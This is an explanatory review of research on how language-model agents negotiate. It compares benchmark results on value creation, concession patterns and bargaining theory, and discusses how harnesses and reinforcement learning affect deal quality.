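The car-sale experiment and SocialRL measured different things, so their results need not conflict. In the car-sale experiment, Cosentino and colleagues gave agents accurate knowledge of the counterpart's priorities, and it didn't get them better deals. They didn't test whether the agents could predict the answer to a particular offer. Hua and colleagues did test this in the SocialRL work and found that agents were weak at it, and training on reasoning about the counterpart led to better deals. A seller who knows that the buyer wants fast delivery still has to judge whether the buyer would pay $2,000 more for it. A seller who can't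 judge that, and who has instructions to reach a deal, may well include fast delivery at no extra charge in the hope that the buyer accepts.

That explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it. The models in the car sale have roughly 60 and 170 times as many parameters as the one in SocialRL, and they may predict the buyer's responses well but concede anyway because they are habitually agreeable, which Hua and colleagues attribute to the way assistants are trained. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the car sellers an accurate forecast of the buyer's response to each possible offer. If the sellers still made gifts, the problem would be how they choose offers.

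The two groups agree on prompting. Having the large models spell out a trade before each offer didn't help them, and having the small model spell out beliefs and forecasts hurt its results. Both prompts were simple templates. PieArena's harness, which keeps running notes on the other side, is a more elaborate attempt at the same thing.

TERMS-Bench suggests that the kind of information also matters. Claude Opus 4.7 did very well once it knew its counterpart's true type, including the reservation price. A model can turn a reservation price into an offer almost directly, by proposing something just inside it. Models did poorly when they had to turn a ranking of ten contract terms into a package, or probabilities into a decision about how much risk to take. This comparison spans different models and games, so it is only suggestive, but it would explain why the same systems seem to bargain well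 in one test and badly in another.

The one clear benefit of the summary in the car sale was more efficient deals. When both Qwen3 agents had it, the average distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal fell from 0.084 to 0.053 and the two sides' combined score rose slightly. The buyer took all of that increase, and the seller ended up slightly worse off than when neither agent had the summary. With DeepSeek-R1, the combined score also rose, and both sides gained.

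## Finding trades that make both sides better off

A halfway deal is easy to find because neither side has to learn anything about the other. In the job offer example, the two sides lose two thirds of the pie by settling for one. Adding up their points on each issue shows where the loss comes from.

| Issue | Worst for the pair | Middle | Best for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary (employer + candidate) | Low: 20 + 0 = 20 | 10 + 30 = 40 | High: 0 + 60 = 60 |
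| Start date (employer + candidate) | Late: 0 + 20 = 20 | 30 + 10 = 40 | Early: 60 + 0 = 60 |

The halfway deal is worth 80 points to the two sides combined, and the best deal is worth 120. Their BATNAs, which are what they would get without a deal, already total 60 points, so the halfway deal gains them only 20 of the 60 points they could gain by agreeing.

Points add up across issues, so the two sides get the largest total by choosing the option with the most combined points on each issue, although each side can see only its own points. If a term gains or loses value at a steady rate for each side, its combined value is highest at one end of the scale. The middle is as good as the ends only when the two sides care equally and want opposite things. With diminishing returns, the middle can be better than either end. For example, if a candidate badly needs two weeks before starting but hardly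 cares about a third, a middle start date may be best for the pair.

### Shared preferences and bets on the future

Some terms need no trade because both sides want the same thing. Suppose the firm has two offices and each side would gain 10 points from the same one. Choosing it adds 20 points to their combined score. An employer who assumes the candidate prefers the other office may offer that one as a concession, and if the candidate accepts, both sides miss out on their 10 points.

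Contingent terms, such as the approval bonus in PieArena's IP License scenario, take effect only if some event happens. Suppose the inventor puts the chance of regulatory approval at 60 per cent and the firm puts it at 20 per cent. A $1 million approval bonus is worth $600,000 to the inventor, and the firm expects it to cost $200,000. If the inventor accepts $400,000 less up front, each side expects to be $200,000 better off.

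The clause makes both sides better off only according to their own forecasts. If the regulator approves the invention, the firm ends up $600,000 worse off than it would have been without the clause. If the regulator doesn't, the inventor ends up $400,000 worse off. The firm should also ask why the inventor is confident, since an inventor who knows the invention well may be right. Zhu and colleagues ranked the models on IP License by pie share, so their results don't show how much of this kind of value the models found.

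### Two issues were hard for the models of 2023

Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, gave early chat models much simpler versions of these problems, with only one or two issues. Payoffs ran from 0 to 1. Each side got 0 if they failed to agree and 0.5 if they split everything evenly without trading. Meta's Llama 2 models didn't qualify because they reached no agreement in ten attempts at a one-issue game. Some of the other models couldn't complete games with more than two issues.

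When both sides wanted the same thing on a single issue, copies of GPT-4 agreed only 58 per cent of the time, but when they did agree, their average payoff was a nearly perfect 0.99. Copies of Claude 2 agreed 75 per cent of the time but averaged 0.61, so they often settled on something that neither wanted.

The models did worse at trading across issues. In the game with two contested issues that the sides weighted differently, average payoffs in agreed deals ranged from 0.45 to 0.56 across the six models, which is hardly better than splitting everything evenly. GPT-4 reached agreement in only 5 per cent of its runs, partly because an agreement counted only if the two agents' private notes contained matching terms. Davidson and colleagues concluded that cooperative games were the hardest for the models they tested.

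### SnyderMed: models and students against their own kind

SnyderMed, the job offer that Zhu and colleagues used for mirror-play, is much harder. Salary and bonuses can take any value within limits, while start date, location, job assignment and benefits have fixed options. The parties' interests clash on some of these terms and align on others.

The 23 pairs of business students reached an average normalized total pie of 0.874, with a standard deviation of 0.085. They were at the end of a negotiation course, so this is a baseline for trained negotiators. With so few pairs, the average for students like these could plausibly be from about 0.84 to 0.91.

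Each model negotiated 20 times against a copy of itself in each mode. The averages below cover only talks that ended in a verified deal, with matching terms and no broken constraints. The comparisons with the students use the Mann–Whitney test, which is a test of whether one group's results tend to rank above the other's. The q-value is a p-value corrected for making 13 comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues treat anything below 0.05 as significant.

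| Model | Base: pie (deals) | Against students | Harness: pie (deals) | Against students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 (19) | Higher, q = 0.003 | 0.970 (19) | Higher, q = 0.002 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 (20) | Higher, q = 0.002 | 0.948 (18) | Higher, q = 0.009 |
| Grok 4 | 0.943 (18) | Higher, q = 0.010 | 0.941 (18) | Higher, q = 0.018 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 (19) | Unclear, q = 0.059 | 0.941 (18) | Higher, q = 0.014 |
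| Grok 3 Mini | 0.902 (16) | Unclear, q = 0.284 | 0.938 (15) | Unclear, q = 0.068 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 (19) | Unclear, q = 0.268 | 0.962 (15) | Higher, q = 0.002 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 (18) | Unclear, q = 0.234 | 0.934 (18) | Unclear, q = 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.822 (19) | Lower, q = 0.027 | 0.860 (17) | Unclear, q = 0.603 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 (16) | Lower, q = 0.030 | 0.891 (16) | Unclear, q = 0.570 |
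| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 (18) | Lower, q = 0.008 | 0.895 (16) | Unclear, q = 0.570 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 (19) | Lower, q = 0.002 | 0.903 (20) | Unclear, q = 0.392 |
| o4-mini | 0.780 (19) | Lower, q = 0.003 | 0.860 (20) | Unclear, q = 0.751 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 (20) | Lower, q < 0.001 | 0.860 (12) | Unclear, q = 0.640 |

Without the harness, three models beat the students, six did worse, and four showed no clear difference. At the extremes, a randomly chosen GPT-5 deal creates more total value for the two sides than a randomly chosen student deal about 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for a Gemini 2.5 Flash deal (counting ties as half).

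Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800 when bargaining with its own copy, leaving a fifth of the available value unclaimed. The margin of error was 0.012, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.025, less than a third of the students'. Its copies therefore seem to have settled for much the same mediocre value each time. Yet in base-mode cross-play on the two multi-issue scenarios, it had the highest estimated skill of all 13 models at winning a large share from other models, although several others were statistically level with it.

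Shared habits can lead two copies of a model into the same poor compromise, and a good result against a copy may not carry over to other opponents. Two students are different people who each have to work out how the other negotiates, so their results aren't quite comparable with those of two copies. GPT-5's negotiations with students, covered later, show how one model does with people.

### What the harness adds

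Zhu and colleagues call their harness "shared-intentionality" scaffolding, after the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of human collaboration, in which people pursue joint goals while keeping track of one another's perspectives. The name overstates the collaboration, because the agents share none of their notes and the planning prompt is about getting the best deal for one's own side.

The notes come from a state-tracking prompt. They record both sides' current offers, the best complete package the other side has proposed so far, and where the other side has moved or held firm. They also list the other side's apparent limits and rate each issue as high, medium or low priority for that side. An issue counts as high if the other side says so or keeps resisting on it, and as low if it gives way easily. Each entry is labeled "Stated" or "Hypothesis" so that a guess isn't treated as a fact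 a few rounds later.

A second prompt, for the plan, includes advice to start with an ambitious offer, to change approach if the last message didn't work, and to cite the other side's earlier, better offer if that side tries to backtrack. It also includes advice to give up issues that matter little to one's own side in exchange for issues that matter a lot to it and little to the other side.

In the job offer example, an employer's tracker might rate the candidate's priorities as "high (Stated)" for salary and "low (Hypothesis)" for the start date, after the candidate has conceded on it twice. The planner would then propose a high salary in return for an early start. The base model isn't told to look for trades, so that advice alone may explain part of the harness's effect.

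With the harness, six of the 13 models improved significantly on their base results. Grok 3 rose most, from 0.854 to 0.962, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.800 to 0.903. GPT-5's change from 0.960 to 0.970 was within the noise, but it was already getting 96 per cent of the pie and had little left to gain. No model using the harness was significantly worse than the students. This doesn't show that every model matched them, because three still averaged 0.860, with wide margins of error.

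To see which part of the harness matters, the researchers ran 12 of the models with only the tracker. The numbers below are Cliff's δ, which is the chance that a random deal with the added module has a bigger pie than a random base deal, minus the chance that it has a smaller one. A dagger marks a significant gain.

| Model | Tracker only | Tracker and planner |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.88 † | 0.77 † |
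| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.54 † | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 † | 0.56 † |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.41 † |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.65 † |
| Grok 3 | 0.22 | 0.78 † |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.71 † |
| GPT-5 | 0.00 | −0.09 |

The tracker alone helped three models significantly and the full harness helped six, so Zhu and colleagues credit planning with doubling the number. Grok 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got most of their gain from the planner, but Grok 4.1 Fast got all of its gain from the tracker, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost most of its gain when the planner was added. The researchers didn't test the planner alone, so it might work just as well without the tracker. They also didn't have models spend the same extra effort on a neutral prompt, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from thinking for longer.

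### Fewer deals and worse arithmetic

The averages leave out failed talks, which were more common with the harness. Across all 13 models, verified deals fell from 240 to 222 out of 260. Grok 3 dropped from 19 deals to 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 20 to 12. If failed talks count as a pie of zero, the average pie over all models is 0.79 without the harness and 0.78 with it. By that measure, Grok 3 falls from 0.81 to 0.72, while Claude Opus 4.5, which reached a deal every time with the harness, rises from 0.76 to 0.90.

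So the harness improved the deals that models reached, but it did not improve their average result once failed negotiations were counted. Some deals may have been lost because the two sides agreed in conversation but submitted different terms. The average for completed deals may also have risen partly because some mediocre deals failed and were no longer included. The written plans in the car-sale experiment also led to more failed talks.

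The harness also made some models worse at arithmetic. At the end of a multi-issue negotiation, each agent reports what the final deal is worth to its side, and only an exact answer counts as correct. In cross-play on Hire Talent and IP License, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80.0 to 56.8 per cent with the harness, Grok 3 Mini's from 80.6 to 62.5, and o4-mini's from 95.8 to 83.5. GPT-5.2 stayed at 100 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the notes and plans overload a context already full of instructions, scoring rules and messages, but they didn't test this.

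Exact arithmetic seems to matter little for finding trades. Grok 3 got its own total right only about 15 per cent of the time in these scenarios, but still reached 0.962 of the pie in SnyderMed. An agent can know that salary matters more to the candidate than to the firm without being able to add up the package. Arithmetic errors are riskier when a deal is close to the BATNA, because the agent may accept something worse than walking away. GPT-4.1, which got its total right about 5 per cent of the time, met its own BATNA in 96.8 per cent of its multi-issue deals without the harness and 89.6 per cent with it. A firm could avoid much of this risk by having an ordinary program calculate the total before the agent accepts.

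### AgenticPay: easy agreements and unclaimed value

In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in consumer purchases. Their benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. Agents see product pictures and descriptions. Every message must contain a complete contract with a price and several other terms, such as delivery time, return policy or length of lease. The talks end when both sides propose the same contract, or after 20 rounds. The same model plays every buyer and seller, so this is also mirror-play.

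Every term has a value in money, and walking away is worth zero. The largest possible pie for a buyer and a seller is then

P* = V − C + Σ max (b + s)T + Σ max [b(d) + s(d)]

V is the most the buyer would pay for the basic product, and C is the seller's cost. The first sum covers terms set on a scale. T is the setting, and b and s are what each unit is worth to the buyer and the seller. The second sum covers terms chosen from a menu of options, d. The price doesn't appear because every dollar the buyer pays goes to the seller.

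Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a lamp that costs the seller $70. Delivery can take one to five days, and each day costs the buyer $4 and saves the seller $1. A right to return the lamp is worth $8 to the buyer and costs the seller $3. The best contract has one-day delivery and a right of return, which gives the two sides a combined gain of $30 − $3 + $5 = $32. With three-day delivery and no right of return, the combined gain is $30 − $9 = $21, or 66% of the maximum, though both contracts can look reasonable in conversation.

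The models typically ended up around the second one. The average pie in their agreements ranged from 0.57 of the maximum for the open-weight model InternVL3-38B to 0.67 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so on average 33 to 43 per cent of the value went unclaimed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 0.05 of the maximum most often, in 21.2 per cent of its agreements.

| Model | Out of time | Average pie, failures as zero | Score, one buyer and one seller | Score, larger markets |
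|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 0.54 | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 0.41 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 0.43 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7% | 0.35 | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 0.29 | 31.5 | 20.0 |

The third column scores talks as zero if they fail or if the deal leaves either side with a loss. Its averages are much lower than those for agreed contracts, and too few talks ran out of time to explain the gap. Most of the difference must come from contracts that left one side worse off than no deal, which is a more serious failure than missing a good trade.

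The scores in the last two columns, out of 100, need some care. They combine the size of the pie with how evenly the two sides divide it and take off 1 per cent for each extra round:

score = 0.99^(t − 1) × (20 + 80 × 4 × r₁ × r₂)

Here t is the round in which the sides agree, and r₁ and r₂ are their surpluses divided by P*. An immediate deal that captures the whole pie but splits it 90 to 10 scores about 49, while an even split of two thirds of the pie scores about 56, so Gemini's overall score of 42.3 doesn't mean it found 42 per cent of the value.

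In 2023, GPT-4 could seldom agree with a copy of itself on two issues in the games of Davidson and colleagues. Models now agree on full contracts within three to seven rounds on average, but they still often miss better ones. The best models in SnyderMed show that this isn't a fixed limit. However, scores from SnyderMed and AgenticPay aren't directly comparable, because a careless deal may earn 0.3 of the pie in one scenario and 0.8 in another. AgenticPay also capped each response at 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, which left little room for comparing packages.

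### Adding buyers and sellers

When Liu and colleagues added more buyers or sellers, the average score fell from 36.4 to 30.7. The two open-weight models and Gemini account for nearly all of the drop. GPT-5.4 lost 1.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.7. Their scores on the whole benchmark vary by about a point from run to run, so neither drop is strong evidence of a real decline.

The lower scores may reflect poor choices of partner rather than worse bargaining once agents were paired. In a larger market, P* is the biggest pie that any buyer and seller could make together, so an agent that picks the wrong partner loses points even if the pair finds every trade open to them. Gemini's average pie, counting failures as zero, fell from 0.58 to 0.52, but that figure also depends on both the choice of partner and the quality of the deal.

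The agents in AgenticPay keep a private scratchpad somewhat like PieArena's notes. Removing it from Qwen3-VL-32B cut the score by 3.5 points with one buyer and one seller and by 5.7 points in larger markets, which have more counterparts to track. A more elaborate method that simulates the opponent's replies added only 1.4 points on a subset of 32 tasks, a gain that could easily be chance.

PieArena's tracker rates how much the other side cares about each issue. AgenticPay's scratchpad has lines for the other side's reservation price, its tactics and the agent's own strategy, but no line for the terms the other side values. This difference may matter for finding trades, because an agent can use an estimate of the reservation price to haggle but can't learn from it that the buyer would pay more for delivery tomorrow. Liu and colleagues didn't test a scratchpad with a line for what the other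 side values.

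## Making offers, conceding and walking away

When price is the only open term, the two sides are dividing a fixed gain. If a house is worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller, that gain is $10,000. A negotiator can concede more of it than necessary, or hold out until the other side leaves and neither gets anything. Each side usually knows only its own reservation price, the worst price it would accept, so guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely.

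Economists studied this problem long before language models existed, and two of their results are useful yardsticks for judging an agent's offers.

### What patience is worth

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed two parties who take turns proposing how to split a pie of size 1. A share received one round later is worth only δ times as much to a party, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient party. Unlike most real bargainers, the two parties know each other's values and patience.

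Suppose both have the same δ, and call the proposer's share x. A party that refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore has to offer δx, and has no reason to offer more:

x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ)

At δ = 0.9, the first mover gets 0.526 of the pie and the other party 0.474. The other party accepts at once because waiting can't bring anything better.

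When the seller's patience, δ_s, differs from the buyer's, δ_b, a seller who moves first gets (1 − δ_b)/(1 − δ_sδ_b). A seller with patience 0.9 facing a buyer with patience 0.8 gets 0.71. If they swap patience levels, the seller still moves first but gets only 0.36.

### Why some worthwhile trades fail

Rubinstein's parties always agree because each knows what the other would accept. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any bargaining procedure will miss some worthwhile trades when both reservation prices are private and neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Their proof assumes that both parties act in their own interest, that neither expects to lose by taking part, and that no outsider subsidizes the deal.

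This happens because the buyer gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them, and the seller gains by asking more than their cost. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied this procedure, also in 1983. In one equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c asks 2c/3 + 1/4 wherever a trade is possible. A buyer who values the item at 0.60 then bids 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.40 asks 0.52, so they don't trade, although a sale would have created 0.20 of value.

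With these strategies, the two sides trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least a quarter. No other procedure does better on average in this case. The expected gain would be 1/6 if every worthwhile trade went ahead, and with these strategies it is 9/64, or about 84 per cent of that. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains.

A missed deal is not always an error, because a seller has to refuse some acceptable prices to have a chance at better ones. A seller that drops to its limit whenever a buyer resists will close nearly every deal, but a buyer that expects this has no reason to pay more. One failed negotiation is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent bargains. A fairer test is what it earns over many negotiations, with failures counted as zero. If a pair of agents secures more than the theoretical maximum without either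 accepting losses, at least one of them could have earned more by bargaining harder.

### An early comparison with the theory

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (2024), Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues at Google had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over a single item. The seller's cost and the buyer's value were each set at one of ten levels from $1,000 to $1,900, and the agents held ten conversations for each of the 100 combinations. In their messages, the agents could only make an offer, answer one, or leave the negotiation.

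The agents traded in about 92 per cent of cases where the value exceeded the cost, and in about 5 per cent where it was lower. They secured 92.7 per cent of the possible gains. The researchers compared this with a theoretical ceiling of about 74 per cent, which applies to an unfavourable spread of values. The closer comparison is 84 per cent, because costs and values here were spread evenly over the same range, and the agents exceeded that too. This doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes perfectly rational parties who know how likely each cost and value is. It suggests that the agents revealed more about their limits, or conceded more easily, than fully strategic bargainers would.

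In a second experiment both agents knew both limits, and the prompt told them either to be patient or to close quickly because they were busy. Sellers always moved first, and they took about 78 per cent of the pie when both sides were busy and 63 per cent when both were patient. In Rubinstein's formula, those shares correspond to δ = 0.28 and δ = 0.59. The change is in the direction he predicted, and the seller's share stayed roughly constant as the pie grew, which also fits the formula. However, the formula gives a δ for any share above one half, so the estimates are weak evidence. A high first price could also help the seller by raising the buyer's idea of what is reasonable. When both agents were busy and only the buyer knew the other side's limit, the seller's advantage disappeared.

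In early trials the agents treated their price limit as a rough target. Deng and colleagues had to repeat in the prompt that the limit was absolute, and even then a buyer occasionally accepted a price above its maximum because it was close enough. Agents also missed deals that were within both sides' limits. A seller with a cost of $1,000 turned down $1,050 and asked for $1,200, and the buyer, who could have paid up to $1,100, ended the conversation.

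### Binding offers kept apart from talk

In free conversation, it can be hard to tell what counts as an offer. A buyer who writes that similar laptops sell for $900 may be proposing that price or only citing it. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* by having agents act through tool calls, structured commands that a program carries out. One command makes a binding offer, and another accepts or rejects it. Other commands send a non-binding message, look up past prices or quit. The seller posts the first price, and the talks last at most ten rounds.

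The items come from 2,332 listings on Craigslist and Amazon. Each agent's prompt states its reservation price and requires the agent to calculate its surplus before acting. The prompt also recommends tactics, such as opening aggressively and making smaller and smaller concessions, so the results partly measure how well a model follows good advice.

The researchers measure three things:

- Individual rationality: whether an agent avoids every price beyond its own reservation price.
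- Surplus share: the agent's pie share in the deals it reaches.
- Gains from trade realized: the deal rate in scenarios where a ZOPA exists. This counts deals, not their value, so it isn't directly comparable with the theoretical 84 per cent.

Five models from 2024 and 2025 each negotiated against every model, including themselves, in both roles. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 items, 400 with a ZOPA and 200 without, for 15,000 negotiations in total. The table covers items with a ZOPA, and "overall" is the pie share multiplied by the deal rate.

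| Model | Buyer: pie share | Buyer: deal rate | Buyer: overall | Seller: pie share | Seller: deal rate | Seller: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 92.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 54.7% |

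OpenAI's o3 leads every column, so taking a large share didn't cost it deals. The order of the bottom three depends on the role.

Sellers took about 63 per cent of the surplus on average, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to the advantage of naming the first price. Sellers may also have been helped by their reservation prices, which were set 10 to 40 per cent below the item's lowest recorded price. Both agents could look up that recorded price, and even a sale at that level left the seller with a profit, so any appeal to market prices favoured the seller. Moving first wasn't enough by itself, since DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly when it bargained with a copy of itself.

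### High openings and calibrated concessions

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its reservation price on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55 per cent of the remaining distance to its reservation price each round. At these average rates, a seller with a reservation price of $100 would open at $304 and then drop to $192, while GPT-4.1's averages give $207 and then $151. A seller that starts high enough can make large, visible concessions and still ask for more than its rivals. As a buyer, o3 conceded the most slowly of the five.

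Gemini 2.5 Pro got its large share as a seller differently, by conceding only 43 per cent of the distance per round, but it had the lowest deal rate of the sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, giving up 67 per cent per round as a buyer, and got the smallest share. Oddly, it also had the most failed talks. Its talks were the shortest, at 5.7 rounds on average, so it may have reached its limit early and quit while the seller was still lowering its price.

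Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's method as price discrimination, which means getting each buyer to pay close to its own maximum. Selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 took 88 per cent of the pie, compared with 68 per cent against its own copy. The high opening leaves room to find out how hard each buyer will resist. This is plausible, but it rests on five models that differ in many other ways, and no other model opened nearly as high. Having GPT-4.1 open at three times its limit would be a simple way to test whether the high opening itself increases the seller's share.

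### Cheap and expensive items

The researchers also sorted the results into fifths by the agent's reservation price. A buyer with a low limit tends to have a narrow ZOPA, so careless concessions give away a larger share of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 17 per cent of the pie in the lowest fifth and 30 per cent in the highest, while o3 stayed between 44 and 50 per cent. Flash's deal rate as a buyer also varied most, from 80 to 90 per cent.

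Bergemann and colleagues conclude that strong negotiators scale their offers to the item's value, while weak ones rely on wide zones of possible agreement (ZOPAs) to make up for their mistakes. The full results only partly support this. DeepSeek-V3 was a mediocre buyer but nearly as steady as o3, and its share ranged from 32 to 38 per cent. Among the sellers, GPT-4.1's share varied least. Loss-making deals were rare at every price level when a ZOPA existed.

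### Training a small model to hold out

Bergemann and colleagues also used the same environment to train two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then applied reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as the only opponent. The table gives results against GPT-4.1 where a ZOPA exists, as deal rate × pie share = overall share, in per cent.

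| Model and role | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70.0 × 22.4 = 15.7 | 86.3 × 40.8 = 35.2 | 69.8 × 20.4 = 14.2 |
| 8B seller | 80.0 × 32.5 = 26.0 | 70.3 × 60.6 = 42.5 | 78.3 × 31.7 = 24.8 |
| 14B buyer | 97.3 × 23.3 = 22.7 | 71.8 × 44.8 = 32.1 | 95.5 × 22.0 = 21.0 |
| 14B seller | 97.3 × 39.4 = 38.3 | 49.3 × 58.0 = 28.6 | 99.0 × 40.2 = 39.8 |

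After imitation training, most of the agents got better terms but closed fewer deals. For the 8B seller and the 14B buyer, the better terms more than made up for the lost deals. The 14B seller held out too long, lost half of its deals and earned less overall. The 8B buyer, the weakest at the start, got better terms and closed more deals. The pattern was the same against o3-mini, which neither training stage had used. Imitation helped most where the untrained models were worst. In the lowest fifth of buyer limits, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8 to 31.5 per cent.

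Reinforcement learning then undid nearly all of this. The reward for each negotiation was:

R = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + pie share

Parsing is the fraction of messages that contain a readable command, and execution is the fraction of those commands that run. Consistency penalizes an agent for accepting or making a worse offer than one already rejected. The last term is zero if there is no deal or if the agent accepts a loss.

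An agent with perfect form scores 1.5 for walking away, 1.7 for a deal that gives it a fifth of the pie, and up to 1.5 for a deal that loses money. Group relative policy optimization, the training method, runs each scenario eight times and makes the choices in above-average runs more likely. When the zone of possible agreement is empty, a run that correctly ends in no deal may score no higher than one that ends in a loss, in which case the agent learns nothing from comparing them. In such scenarios, the 8B seller's rate of loss-making deals fell from 4 per cent to 0.5 per cent or less after imitation training. After reinforcement learning, it rose back to 4 per cent against GPT-4.1 and to 6.5 per cent against o3-mini. The 14B seller's rate stayed at or below 0.25 per cent throughout.

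Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward for pushing the models to close deals at any price. That can explain the loss-making sales but not the drop in earnings. Where a zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) exists, the reward's pie-share term averages roughly the overall share in the table. That share fell in three of the four rows during the stage meant to raise it. An agent that held out would have earned a higher reward on that term.

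The account of the training run is also puzzling. The agents reportedly spent the first 20 steps learning to write valid commands, and during those steps they made loss-making deals more than 30 per cent of the time. Yet the imitation-trained models almost never made such deals when tested. Something other than the reward may have erased what the models learned from imitation. Reinforcement learning doesn't always make agents eager to make deals. In Hua and colleagues' SocialRL work, the trained scheduling agent agreed to fewer meetings and got more value for its principal.

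### The shape of a concession

An average concession rate doesn't show when an agent gives way. Two sellers can both come down by $10,000, one a little in every round and the other all at once in the middle. To capture the difference, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, fit an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

y = d + b·tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the round and y is the offer. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The offers are centred on d, and b is half the total movement. The size of a sets how sudden the movement is, and the offer changes fastest at x = c/a. A seller with d = $235,000, b = $5,000, a = −1 and c = −3 starts close to $240,000, barely moves for a round or two, passes $235,000 in round three and levels off near $230,000.

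The researchers derive two measures from the curve. Burstiness, τ, is the size of a times b, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations, and it represents the peak speed of concession. The Concession-Rigidity Index is

CRI = 1 − 1.32/(|a|T)

where T is the number of rounds and 1.32/|a| is the length of the fast stretch. With T = 6, the seller above has a CRI of 0.78, because most of the movement takes place in a little over one round. If a were −0.3, the fast stretch would last 4.4 rounds and the CRI would be 0.27.

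They applied this to the house sale from the start of this section, where the asking price was $240,000. The human data came from an earlier experiment, and four small OpenAI models each negotiated 100 times against a copy of themselves.

| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer: τ | Buyer: CRI | Seller: τ | Seller: CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
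| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

People typically settled at the midpoint, while two of the models typically settled at the seller's limit, which gave the buyer all the gains from the deal. Only the sellers' curves look roughly human. The results were much the same when the agents exchanged only numbers, without conversation.

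The GPT-4.1-mini buyer's offers centred on $225,000 and the typical deal was at $225,000, so it hardly moved and still got its price. Shah and colleagues nevertheless read its near-zero CRI as a sign that it was too compliant. The formula for CRI contains a but not b, so it measures how concentrated the movement is and ignores how much there was. A buyer that refuses to move can therefore get the same score as one that concedes steadily. The fitted curve also has four adjustable numbers, and the talks averaged only five or six rounds, so a good fit doesn't mean much.

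All four models' buyers centred on $225,000. The instructions may explain this, because the buyer prompts printed for a later experiment give that figure as the target price.

That later experiment varied bargaining power but kept the reservation prices the same. One seller was in no hurry and had plenty of interested buyers, while another had to sell during a recession. One buyer had alternatives, while another had small children and no other house in view. GPT-4.1-mini reached a median price of $232,500 with both the strong and the weak seller. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, and o4-mini's weak seller got $235,000, more than the $226,300 its strong seller got. These models seem to have stuck to the numbers in their prompts and made little consistent use of the circumstances.

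Shah and colleagues also claim that better models don't negotiate better. They tested only four small models from one company, which is too few to establish this, and the large gap between o3 and GPT-4.1 in the tournament is evidence against it.

### One offer, take it or leave it

In the ultimatum game, one party proposes a split and the other either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. This is Rubinstein's game with δ = 0, since the pie vanishes after a rejection. His formula then gives the proposer everything. In experiments, people offer slightly more than 40 per cent on average, and an even split is the most common offer.

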